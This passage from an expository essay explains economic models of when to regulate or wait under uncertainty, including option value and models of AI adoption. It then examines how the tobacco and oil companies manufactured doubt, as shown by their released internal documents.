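Under plain maximin, the regulator would ban the chemical, because a ban's worst outcome, zero, is better than the worst outcome of either alternative. In Stewart's procedure, the ban drops out at the first step because restriction beats it across the whole range of estimates. Restriction then beats permission at the second step, by 0.8 to −12. But if the regulator also takes seriously an expert who puts the chance of harm at 30 percent, restriction scores −1.8 at that estimate and the procedure leads to a ban. Which experts the regulator believes can therefore decide the outcome, so a regulator using this method has to publish the range of estimates and defend both ends of it.

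## Economic models of when to act and when to wait

Stewart's procedure picks the best option on today's estimates. A regulator can often postpone the choice instead, as the academy committee advised over spray cans in 1976. Economists have modeled when this is wise since the 1970s. Whether to wait depends on how much is lost by delaying, how much people learn in the meantime, and which steps are irreversible, so the same uncertainty can favor either acting at once or waiting.

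### Option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a proposal to develop a piece of wilderness. A society that preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but if it develops the land and then discovers that the wilderness was worth more, it can't undo the decision. Preservation therefore has value beyond what people get from the wilderness itself, because it keeps the choice open until they know more. Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion that year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Economists call this extra value "option value" or "quasi-option value". Even an official with no particular dislike of risk will approve irreversible projects too easily if they compare average costs and benefits as if the decision had to be final today, because that comparison leaves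 out option value.

Suppose a new technology is worth 100 in total if people start using it now, or 80 if they start a year later. It has a 10 percent chance of causing an irreversible harm of 300. A regulator can allow it now or delay it for a year while scientists study it.

| | If harmless (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deploy now, permanently** | 100 | −200 | 70 |
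| **Wait a year, learn nothing, deploy** | 80 | −220 | 50 |
| **Wait a year, learn the truth** | 80 | 0 | 72 |
| **Wait a year, with a study that catches half of real harms** | 80 | −110 on average | 61 |
| **Deploy now, watch, stop after a year if harmful** | 100 | −10 | 89 |

Deploying now has a positive expected value, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test, but waiting is slightly better if the study reveals the truth. Delay lowers the expected value by 20, the difference between the first two rows. The knowledge then adds 22, the difference between the second and third rows, and this gain is the option value. If the chance of harm were 9 percent instead of 10, deploying now would be slightly better, with an expected value of 73 compared with 72.8 for waiting.

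The case for waiting also depends on the study being very accurate. If it detects only half of real harms, waiting is worth 61, compared with 70 for deploying at once. Waiting is worth more than 70 only if the study detects at least 91 percent of real harms. Even if it detected all of them, wrongly identifying 3 percent of harmless technologies as harmful would eliminate the gain from waiting.

A poor study can reassure people more than it should. In this example, a finding of no harm from the weaker study lowers the chance of harm only from 10 percent to about 5 percent. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of safety tests for AI, includes a scenario in which new capabilities look safe, but testing has been limited and minor concerns are starting to appear. The paper recommends inferring that the tests have underestimated the risk, perhaps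 by a lot, and spending more on testing. This is sensible because waiting a year achieves little unless a study can find the harm.

In the last row, the regulator can stop the technology after a year. That first year yields 20 in benefits and does at most 30 in harm, so the worst result is −10, and deploying while watching is worth 89. This beats even a perfect study, because the 90 percent of technologies that are harmless lose nothing to delay. Even if monitoring caught the harm only half the time, the plan would still be worth 79.5. But if the whole harm of 300 occurred in the first year, stopping would prevent none of it, and the value would fall back to 70.

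People who agree about the probability of harm may still disagree about whether to wait, possibly because they disagree about whether anyone could withdraw the technology in time. That question is often easier to investigate than the probability of harm.

### When the regulation is the irreversible step

Opponents of regulation can use the same reasoning, because a rule can also be hard to undo. Suppose a rule would make factories install filters that cost 50 and have no resale value. There is a 40 percent chance that the pollution is serious and will do 150 in damage without filters. Regulating at once is worth 0.4 × 150 − 50 = 10. If the government waits a year to learn whether the pollution is serious, it can require filters only if they are needed. Even if serious pollution does 20 in damage during that year, waiting is worth 0.4 × (150 − 20 − 50) = 32.

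Here option value favors delay. Regulating at once would be better if the year's damage exceeded 75, or if factories could resell the filters for 45, because a mistaken rule would then cost only 5. So a government that wants to act early has a reason to choose measures it can reverse at low cost, just as a company that wants to deploy early has a reason to make its product easy to withdraw.

Environmental policy usually involves both kinds of irreversibility. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and power stations and factories are expensive to replace. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) models a government that can cut emissions only once, at a cost it can't recover. The damage from each unit of pollution fluctuates around a trend, and the government doesn't know whether the trend is up or down, but it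 updates its beliefs as it observes the damage. The best policy is to cut emissions once the government is confident enough that the trend is up, and the confidence it needs increases over time.

In this model, larger fluctuations in the cost of pollution lead the government to wait longer on average, which is the usual effect of option value. But a steeper trend in that cost, up or down, leads it to act sooner, even though the future is then harder to predict. Knowing only that the cost is uncertain therefore doesn't settle whether to wait. Waiting has option value mainly because the model assumes the government can act only once and can't reverse its decision. A government that could tighten its rules in small steps, and loosen them again, would lose less by starting early.

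### Gollier, Jullien and Treich's condition

In *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility*, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) showed that expecting to learn more about a danger doesn't always justify a society being more careful in the meantime. In their model, people consume something that leaves a harmful residue, such as fuel that emits carbon dioxide. Later they learn more about how harmful it is and decide how much to consume from then on.

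The prospect of learning has two effects on what they should do now. Better information will let people adapt later, so they have less need to hold back today. But it also makes their future more variable, since they will accept much more exposure if the findings are reassuring, and prudent people set something aside against a variable future. Which effect is larger depends on how people value consumption. If *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction they get from consuming an amount *c*, and the primes mark its successive derivatives, expected learning justifies more precaution now when

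−*u*‴(*c*) / *u*″(*c*) ≥ 2 × [−*u*″(*c*) / *u*′(*c*)]

The left side measures *prudence*, how strongly people tend to save when the future becomes riskier. The bracket on the right measures *risk aversion*, how much they dislike risk. So prudence must be at least twice risk aversion.

Economists often assume that risk aversion is γ/*c*, where γ is a constant. Prudence is then (γ + 1)/*c*, so it is at least twice risk aversion only if γ ≤ 1. If γ is 2, for example, prudence is 3/*c* and twice risk aversion is 4/*c*, so the condition fails. Economists commonly use values between 1 and 4, so it fails for much of the range they consider realistic. When it fails, the prospect of learning is a reason to take a little less precaution today.

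The result rules out the common argument that we should act early simply because the science is unsettled and will improve. It doesn't refute the case for precaution, because it concerns only the effect of *expecting to learn*. A society could have good reasons to cut emissions even if it expected to learn nothing. If nobody can remove the residue later, Arrow and Fisher's option value is an additional reason for restraint, and when γ is above 1 it counteracts the effect of expecting to learn.

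### Why a wider spread of outcomes raises expected damage

Uncertainty also affects how much damage to expect. In *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) argue that doubt about global warming is a reason to worry more, as long as damage grows faster than temperature. Politicians often treat it as a reason to worry less.

Suppose damage equals the square of the warming in degrees. If warming will certainly be 3 °C, damage will be 9. If it is equally likely to be 1 °C or 5 °C, the average warming is still 3 °C, but the average damage is (1 + 25)/2 = 13. The hot outcome adds more damage than the mild one saves. Mathematicians call the general rule Jensen's inequality. If *d* is a damage function that curves upward and *T* is an uncertain temperature, then

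average of *d*(*T*) > *d*(average of *T*)

When damage is the square of temperature, the gap between the two sides is exactly the variance of *T*, the usual measure of spread.

The paper illustrates this by simulating estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The simulation kept the mean at 3 °C and raised the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2.5 °C. Average damage, calculated as the square of warming, rose from 9.27 to 14.83. The chance of more than 5 °C of warming rose from 0.06 percent to 14.5 percent, and the chance of less than 2 °C rose from about 1 percent to 42.5 percent. Greater uncertainty therefore does make a mild outcome more likely, as some people argue, but this does not make up for the higher chance of severe warming.

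The conclusion also holds for a damage function that curves upward more gently than the square. Lewandowsky and colleagues quote one favored by the economist William Nordhaus, with which the same increase in spread slightly more than doubles expected damage. Uncertainty has a similar effect on sea defenses. If the sea is expected to rise by half a meter, with a standard deviation of 0.36 meters, engineers must raise a dyke by about a meter to keep the risk of flooding the same.

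The first of the argument's two conditions is that damage must accelerate as the dose rises. If a moderate dose of a pollutant already kills every fish in a lake, a larger dose can do no more, and a wider spread of possible doses around the moderate one would lower expected damage. Economists widely assume that climate damage accelerates, but acceleration has to be established separately for each hazard.

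The other condition is that the average must stay the same, which advocates can easily forget. Lewandowsky, Ballard and Pancost (2015), in *Uncertainty as knowledge*, discuss the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's decision to lower the bottom of its likely range for climate sensitivity from 2 °C to 1.5 °C, leaving the top at 4.5 °C. They report an analysis by Freeman and co-authors which found that, under many reasonable assumptions, this apparently good news raised the expected risk. But if every value in the range is equally likely, average squared warming falls from 11.1 to 9.75, because the mean has dropped. Expected damage rises only if the extra probability at the bottom of the range comes with enough extra probability at the top.

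Even when both conditions hold, it follows only that greater uncertainty makes inaction more costly, not that any particular measure is worth its cost. The cost of a measure may also be uncertain and rise at an increasing rate.

### Acemoglu and Lensman: learning as time passes

Recent models of AI regulation also deal with timing. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may have a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster will occur at a random date. From then on, the technology does lasting damage in every sector that uses it, and some sectors can't switch back. The damage is greater if the technology has become more productive. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there will never be one.

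In the simplest case, a sector should adopt the new technology once

*N* − *O* > μλη × [*O*/(ρ − *g*) + (δ − 1)*N*/(ρ − *h*)]

The left side is the immediate gain, the sector's output with the new technology (*N*) minus its output with the old one (*O*). The right side is the expected loss. The probability that the danger exists is μ, and if it does, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive. The chance that the sector gets stuck is η. The bracket is the output the sector would forgo by not going back to the old technology plus the net damage it would suffer, where δ is damage as a multiple of output. The discount rate is ρ, and *g* and *h* are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

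Adoption should be gradual, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. The paper's illustration assumes a 20 percent initial probability that the technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, half the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch away from it, and damage would be one to five times output. If no disaster occurs, the probability of danger falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

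Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, because of the term ρ − *h*, the discount rate minus the growth rate. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a permanent damage that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of 71 at the slower growth rate and 500 at the faster one. A short delay also matters less when growth is faster, since most of the benefit lies far in the future. The effect is so strong partly because the faster growth rate, 3.8 percent, is very close to the discount rate. It also depends on the damage being large. If a disaster would do less damage than the value of what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

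Companies will adopt a new technology too early if other people bear part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, because the most harmful uses may be among the most profitable, as when a social media platform earns money from disinformation. A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems. If that is too complicated, a government can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until people are more confident that it is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, though the term usually means a supervised trial of limited size and length.

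The case for slow adoption assumes that people learn about the danger over time, at a rate that does not depend on how many sectors use the technology. The authors argue in defense that people can often recognize misuse before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning, and that faster adoption could be best if other measures prevented misuse. The figures of 40 and 60 years therefore illustrate how caution can add up under these assumptions, but are a poor guide to how long adoption of any real technology should take.

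### Gans: learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption in a model where a government chooses how widely people adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. The government therefore learns nothing about harm unless there is some adoption, and full adoption would reveal for certain whether AI is harmful.

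Suppose that in each period full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. If the government cannot learn whether AI is harmful, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 25 percent. Now suppose that adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, that the government can reverse adoption in the second, and that it values a second-period benefit at 0.9 of a first-period one. It should then adopt AI fully if the probability of harm is below about 39 percent. At 35 percent, it expects to lose 0.4 in the first period, but it accepts this loss because there is a 65 percent chance that AI proves harmless and the benefits continue.

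Gans compares this with Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, which he calls "lab learning". The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best level of adoption in the first period. A government is optimistic if adoption looks worthwhile on present evidence, and pessimistic otherwise.

| | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **People learn through use** | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
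| **People learn in the lab** | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists don't change |

The chance to learn more is a reason to delay mainly when adoption is irreversible and the government would otherwise have gone ahead. Gans also finds that the more a government invests in limiting harm, for example through better cybersecurity, the less it needs to learn about the harm, whether by adopting quickly or by waiting.

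Which assumption is more realistic depends on the harm. Laboratory tests can show whether a chemical is toxic to animals. They are much less able to show how students' study habits will change over several years when an AI model can write their essays, because that depends on how teachers and other students respond. A government might reasonably require tests before release for harms like toxicity and rely on monitoring for harms like changes in study habits.

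Gans's argument for rapid adoption is weakest in assuming that the discovery of harms rises in proportion to adoption. If a trial on 1 percent of users would reveal most harms, the government could learn almost as much from it as from full adoption, at a small fraction of the risk. Learning through use would then be a reason to run trials early and delay wide adoption until the results are in. The argument is strongest for harms that appear only at scale, but these may also be the hardest to reverse.

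### Limits on a developer who knows more than the regulator

Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, assume that everyone learns the same things at the same time. In practice, a company usually knows more about its own product than the regulator does, and has reasons not to share bad news. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a regulator who doesn't know what a developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. In their model, research is irreversible, and the developer wants to take it further than the regulator does, perhaps because other people bear some of the harm.

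The regulator's main worry is "weak optimism", when a developer is just confident enough to continue although the regulator, with the same information, would stop. Suppose the next step in development is worth 10 if the technology is safe and does 40 in harm if it isn't, and the developer bears half the harm. The regulator would want to stop once the probability of harm passed 20 percent, but the developer would continue until it reached 33 percent. A steady tax on research doesn't reliably solve this, because the developer may get just enough reassurance at each stage to keep paying. If the possible harm is a rare catastrophe, each month without one gives the developer some reassurance.

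The policy with the best guaranteed result charges the developer a fixed entry fee, adds no further charge on research, and then imposes a hard limit. Below the limit, the developer pays nothing extra to continue and gets nothing extra for stopping, so it responds to bad news as readily as any policy could make it. It must stop at the limit even if it has become more optimistic. The regulator should raise or lower the limit as its own knowledge improves, but not because of the developer's claims.

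A hard limit comes out best because the regulator judges each policy by the worst way the developer might learn, much as maximin judges an option by its worst outcome. A regulator with good evidence about how companies learn might do better with a more flexible rule. The result is most useful when the regulator knows least, but in those cases the limit will sometimes stop a safe technology.

Koh and Sanguanmoo extended their idea two years later in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026). In this model, people learn both by waiting and by scaling the technology up, so it covers the cases that divide Acemoglu and Lensman from Gans. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in control and had only its own information. It then sets that pace as a ceiling, which it adjusts as new information comes in. The developer may expand more slowly but never faster.

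The speed limit guarantees a result at least as good, on average, as the regulator could have achieved by controlling the technology itself. The developer is always at least as keen to expand as society is, and at least as well informed, so any reason it has for holding back would also persuade the regulator. If it wants to go too fast, the limit stops it. The speed limit is also provably the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never want to revise for reasons it could have foreseen. This matters because companies can exploit a regulator they expect to give way.

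Both results depend on the developer's bias running in one direction. A speed limit does nothing for a useful technology that companies neglect, such as a vaccine that brings them little profit. The model also has only one developer, so it doesn't cover a rival in another country that ignores the limit. The proof shows what kind of rule to use, but not how high to set the ceiling. For that, a regulator must still estimate the benefits, the harms and how much it expects to learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slower expansion can give people time to develop safeguards, which would justify a lower ceiling if they used the time for that.

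### Kaivanto's red, amber and green rule

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, weighs false positives against false negatives. Each error has an expected cost, which is its probability on present knowledge multiplied by how much worse it is than the right decision. The rule depends on their ratio:

*R* = (chance it is harmless × cost of restricting it wrongly) / (chance it is harmful × cost of permitting it wrongly)

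The regulator should restrict the technology now if *R* is very small (a red light), permit it now if *R* is very large (a green light), and wait and monitor if *R* is in between (an amber light).

How extreme *R* must be depends on how well scientific studies can tell harmful technologies from harmless ones. Kaivanto measures this by *d*′, the distance between the average readings for the two kinds, in standard deviations. The regulator should restrict the technology if a study gives a reading above

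*x*\* = (ln *R*)/*d*′ + *d*′/2

where 0 is the average reading for a harmless technology. The light is red when *x*\* is so low that practically any reading would exceed it, and green when it is so high that practically none would. In either case there is no point in waiting for the study. If "practically" means a chance of less than 1 percent that the study would change the decision, the formula gives these thresholds:

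| How well studies separate harmful from harmless (*d*′) | How many times larger one expected cost must be than the other for a red or green light |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (hardly at all) | 1.3 |
| 1 (moderately) | 17 |
| 2 (well) | 770 |

The technology in the worked example on option value has a 90 percent chance of being harmless. Wrongly restricting it would cost 100 and wrongly permitting it 200, so *R* is 90/20, or 4.5. It gets an amber light if studies are moderately good and a green light if they are very poor. This matches the earlier finding that waiting is worthwhile only if the study is good enough. It also means that weak science is itself a reason to decide now, choosing whichever option has the lower expected cost. Kaivanto suggests that this can explain some political polarization. People who don't trust scientists to tell harmful from harmless see no use in waiting for more studies,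 so a small difference in how they weigh the two errors is enough to put them on opposite sides.

Kaivanto identifies the red light with the weak version of the precautionary principle and the green light with a weak version of the innovation principle. A regulator can accept both, because they apply to different values of *R*. The strongest version of either principle treats one of the errors as an infinite loss, so evidence never changes the light. Supervised trials fit the amber range because keeping a technology small for a set period limits the harm from permitting it wrongly while the regulator learns the other numbers.

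The rule works only if someone can list the costs. Kaivanto thinks a regulator can do this for a particular application of AI, such as a medical device, but not for a general-purpose model, whose possible uses and misuses are open-ended. Trials justified by this rule would therefore have to cover one application at a time. Even then, interest groups will dispute the costs. A company and a campaign group could both apply the formula correctly to the same product, with the company getting green and the campaign group getting red.

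## Company archives and the manufacture of doubt

Like the developers in Koh and Sanguanmoo's models, American cigarette makers knew more about their product than the regulator did. They also spent heavily to persuade the public that the dangers of smoking were an open question. Critics suspected this for decades but could prove it only after leaks and lawsuits released the companies' files. Those files are the best evidence of manufactured doubt, the deliberate exaggeration of scientific uncertainty to protect a product or policy, because they let researchers compare what people in a company told each other with what they told customers.

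### From the cancer studies to the Frank Statement

Among British men over 45, lung cancer became six times as common between 1930 and 1945. According to *Medicine and the Public*, doctors at first suspected that they were simply getting better at diagnosing it. A study published in 1947 pointed to cigarettes, but it had little influence because it relied on statistical correlation, which few people then accepted as an explanation of disease.

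Two larger studies followed in 1950, one in the United States and one in Britain. In the British study, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 hospital patients who had other diseases. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. The odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among the cancer patients. A scientist could still have honest doubts in 1950, because a comparison of this kind can't rule out some other factor, such as an inherited trait, that leads people both to smoke and to develop cancer.

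In December 1953 the heads of the main cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, as Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* recounts. According to the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), an appeal ruling in the federal government's case against the industry, they agreed to hire a public relations firm together. They also agreed that none of them would advertise its own brand as less likely to cause what a planning memo called "you-know-what". On January 4, 1954, they published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. In it they said that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer, that cigarettes were not harmful, and that more research was needed, and they held this position for more than forty years.

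The companies also promised to pay for that research, and in 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to do so. Their public relations adviser, John W. Hill, had convinced them that supporting science was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024). Sugar producers had created a similar foundation in 1943, although writers often credit the tobacco companies with inventing this method. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes that the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director.

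### The memos and their release

The most famous document in the archive is a 1969 proposal from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to add defensive text to its advertisements. Its unknown author wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The fuller extract in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* makes the line sound less like a confession, because the author adds that a controversy would let the company "put across the real facts about smoking and health". The memo is therefore weak evidence that its author believed cigarettes were deadly, though it is good evidence of a plan to create controversy.

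In a 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer of the industry's Tobacco Institute wrote that the industry had relied for nearly twenty years on a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", while calling for more research as the only way to settle the matter.

Panzer's memo became public in 1988 as evidence in a lawsuit over a smoker's death. The first large release of company documents came in 1994, when someone calling himself "Mr. Butts" sent a few thousand to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Merrell Williams had taken them from a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson. The following year, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a series of articles about them, beginning with *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995). According to *The Policy Dystopia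 Model* (2016), the companies released millions more under their 1998 settlement with 46 states. Anyone can now search the collection online.

The federal government used the documents in a civil racketeering case it brought in 1999. The trial lasted nine months, with almost 14,000 exhibits and live testimony from 84 witnesses. In 2006 the judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had defrauded smokers for half a century. She ordered them to publish corrections, which appeared in 2017 and 2018.

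### What the companies knew and what they said

The trial record lets readers distinguish what the companies knew from what they said publicly. The appeal ruling summarizes most of the record. Further details come from the Department of Justice's 2010 brief to the Supreme Court, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, and from a 1963 memo by Brown & Williamson's general counsel, which is the subject of PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo*.

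| Subject | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancer** | By 1954 the companies had documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke | "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health" (1954) |
| **Addiction** | Brown & Williamson's general counsel called nicotine "an addictive drug" (1963) | The companies denied for decades that nicotine was addictive |
| **Low-tar brands** | By the early 1970s the companies knew that smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply or smoking more | The companies promoted these brands as less harmful |
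| **Secondhand smoke** | The companies recognized that they had no objective science to support their position | A research center they funded published papers without disclosing the connection |

Timing matters most for the first row. According to the section headings of Kessler's (2006) ruling in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, scientists did not reach a consensus that smoking causes disease until the US Surgeon General's report of 1964, although the companies had privately recognized the growing evidence before then. The claim that nobody had proved the link was therefore arguable in 1954 but false by 1964. Braun and colleagues say the companies still maintained this claim as late as 1999.

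The companies denied fraud in the *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005). They argued that the promises in the Frank Statement were not false when made, that the companies had kept them by funding research for decades, and that the government had not shown that the companies' statements affected anyone's decision to buy cigarettes. The first point has some force, because a company can sincerely promise research and later corrupt it. On appeal, however, the companies' lawyer told the court that they disagreed with Kessler's findings of fact but were not challenging them. Kessler had also not accepted everything the government alleged. She rejected its claim that the companies deliberately held back less hazardous cigarettes.

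### How a demand for certainty wins

Panzer's phrase "without actually denying it" shows why the strategy was so hard to defeat. Scientists can refute a company's claim that cigarettes are safe, but a company that says only that the case is unproven can raise its standard of proof whenever new evidence arrives.

In 2008, the sociologist William Freudenburg and two colleagues named this tactic "scientific certainty argumentation methods", or SCAMs. They argued that science deals in probabilities and rarely proves anything beyond all doubt, so if opponents of regulation can stop an agency from acting until the evidence is unambiguous, they can defeat or postpone most regulations. They don't need to show that the product is safe, or even probably safe, because it stays on sale in the meantime.

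Opponents of regulation also benefit from raising many objections at once. Suppose they raise ten objections to the evidence, and scientists have an 80 percent chance of answering each one within a year. The chance of answering all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so a regulator who insists on certainty will probably still be waiting when the year ends. After a second year the chance would be about 66 percent, but by then the opponents could have thought of more objections. The regulator could therefore keep waiting even as each answer makes the product look more dangerous.

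A regulator can't reject every call for more research, since waiting sometimes has option value. In 1976 the academy committee that advised waiting on spray cans said how long the delay should be, what measurements it would bring and how little harm it would do. The tobacco companies never named a result that would make them concede. Regulators can ask those who want to wait what finding would change their minds and when they expect to have it, a simple test that doesn't require access to their files.

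### ExxonMobil's projections

Oil companies face a similar accusation, and researchers have measured the gap between what the companies knew privately and what they said publicly. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal company documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers for forecasts of global temperature. They found 16 projections in 12 of these documents, dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

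Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the warming observed from its publication until 2019, or until the projection ended. They counted a projection as accurate if the difference was within the margin of error. They compared warming over time, and then warming relative to the change in the atmosphere's heat-trapping effect. The second method avoids penalizing a good climate model for a wrong guess about future emissions. Some graphs contained several projections for different emissions, so the researchers also counted each graph or table once.

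| Accurate projections | Warming over time | Warming relative to heat-trapping effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Counting all 16 projections** | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| **Counting the 12 graphs and tables** | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |

This is the source of the widely quoted figure of 63 to 83 percent. On average, the company's scientists projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04 °C per decade, almost the same as the 0.19 ± 0.03 °C in 18 academic and government projections. They also forecast that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) announced that it had detected a human influence.

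The company's public statements were very different. A 1988 internal memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough "to make reasonable predictions". In 2004 the company said that uncertainty still limited its ability to determine the human role in recent climate change. Rex Tillerson, who succeeded Raymond, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because "the models simply are not that good". In 1982 the company's own planners had projected a difference of 1.3 °C.

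In response to the study, ExxonMobil said that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. It pointed to a New York judge who had praised its careful internal analysis in 2019. But the judge was deciding whether the company had misled investors about the future cost of carbon regulation, so the ruling doesn't address the contrast between ExxonMobil's projections and its public statements.

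A stronger defense of ExxonMobil would start by noting that five of the twelve documents were published papers. The company did not keep its climate science secret, as the tobacco companies did with much of theirs. Its scientists also couldn't know in 1982 that their forecasts would prove accurate. Supran and colleagues argue that these scientists were not especially uncertain, and cite a margin of ±21 percent, compared with ±16 percent for independent researchers. But this is the margin on the average of 16 projections, and averaging cancels out much of the variation. A margin of that size implies that individual projections typically differed from the average by about 40 percent, partly because they assumed different emissions.

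The company could therefore fairly say that it was unsure how much warming to expect, but not that nobody knew whether burning fossil fuels would warm the planet, because none of its scientists' projections allowed for the possibility of no warming. Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell oil shares. These ties are a reason to check their work, which other researchers can do because the documents are public.

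### The repertoire

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued that the tobacco and climate campaigns were similar partly because the same people took part in both. They followed a few prominent American physicists through disputes over smoking, acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming. One of them, Frederick Seitz, directed a research program for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds and then helped found the Marshall Institute, a think tank that cast doubt on global warming. In Oreskes and Conway's account, these men were mainly defending free markets, which they thought environmental regulation threatened.

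Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, looked for common methods across five cases: the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute with its associated scientists. They identified 28 tactics. All five groups

- attacked the design of unfavorable studies,
- recruited reputable people to support them,
- misrepresented data,
- used exaggerated or absolute language, such as "junk science", and
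- sought influence over government.

Goldberg and Vandenberg consider these five tactics the most effective and the best sign that doubt is manufactured. Their evidence doesn't establish either claim. They counted how many groups used each tactic but didn't measure how well it worked, and they chose cases that were already notorious. They also had no comparison group of honest critics. Scientists routinely criticize the design of studies, and environmental campaigners recruit experts, lobby governments and exaggerate, so using the list to test for bad faith would produce many false positives.

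An honest skeptic has little reason to use some other tactics on the list. Four of the five groups suppressed incriminating information, and three hid their involvement, for instance by ghostwriting articles or setting up shell companies. Outsiders usually can't see these tactics without access to internal files, whereas anyone can see the common ones.

### What the archives cannot show

Company memos can't establish how long disinformation delayed government action. Like much writing on tobacco, *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* asserts that disinformation caused "significant delays", but measuring them would require knowing what governments would have done without it. Simulations can show how selective research might mislead people, but not how many years of delay a real campaign caused.

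Britain's experience suggests that doubt about the science was only one cause of weak tobacco regulation. The Royal College of Physicians reported on the dangers of smoking in 1962. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) describes how governments then spent decades working with the industry through voluntary agreements. The first, in 1972, provided for "health hints" on packets, such as advice to leave a long stub. Health warnings became compulsory only in 1991, and they covered just 6 percent of the pack. A government can accept that a product kills people and still regulate it weakly because of lobbying, tax revenue or the number of voters who use it.

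Archives are also a poor guide to companies whose files remain closed. The tobacco papers became public because one man stole some and lawsuits forced the release of the rest, and plaintiffs tend to sue the companies they suspect most. A company that investigated a danger honestly and withdrew its product would probably never face a trial that opened its files. A dishonest company may also leave no record of its deception. The tobacco trial included evidence that employees and lawyers destroyed documents, and executives who remember that trial may now be more careful about what they write down. We don't know what share of corporate doubt is manufactured, and we can't infer from the tobacco companies' deception that another company is deceiving the public.

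Even a complete archive may not show whether a particular doubter was sincere. Someone in the laboratory may know that a product is dangerous while someone in the press office doesn't. According to the Department of Justice, the appeals court in the tobacco case doubted that a court could establish a company's intent to deceive by adding together what different employees knew. It upheld the verdict because the evidence indicated that the senior executives responsible for the statements knew about the contrary research.

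Outside experts are even harder to judge. In the late 1950s Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, argued that inherited traits might explain both smoking and lung cancer. He was also a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers. The money is a good reason to examine his argument closely, but it doesn't prove that he disbelieved it. Further research refuted him by showing, for example, that the risk falls after people stop smoking. Regulators can likewise test any doubter's objection rather than try to establish the motive.

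### The charge of manufactured certainty

*Merchants of Certainty*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, reverses Oreskes and Conway's accusation. It argues that climate advocates came to treat any admission of uncertainty as denial, and exaggerated what scientists knew in order to win support for regulation and lawsuits. The essay focuses on climate targets, emissions scenarios and the role of climate change in extreme weather.

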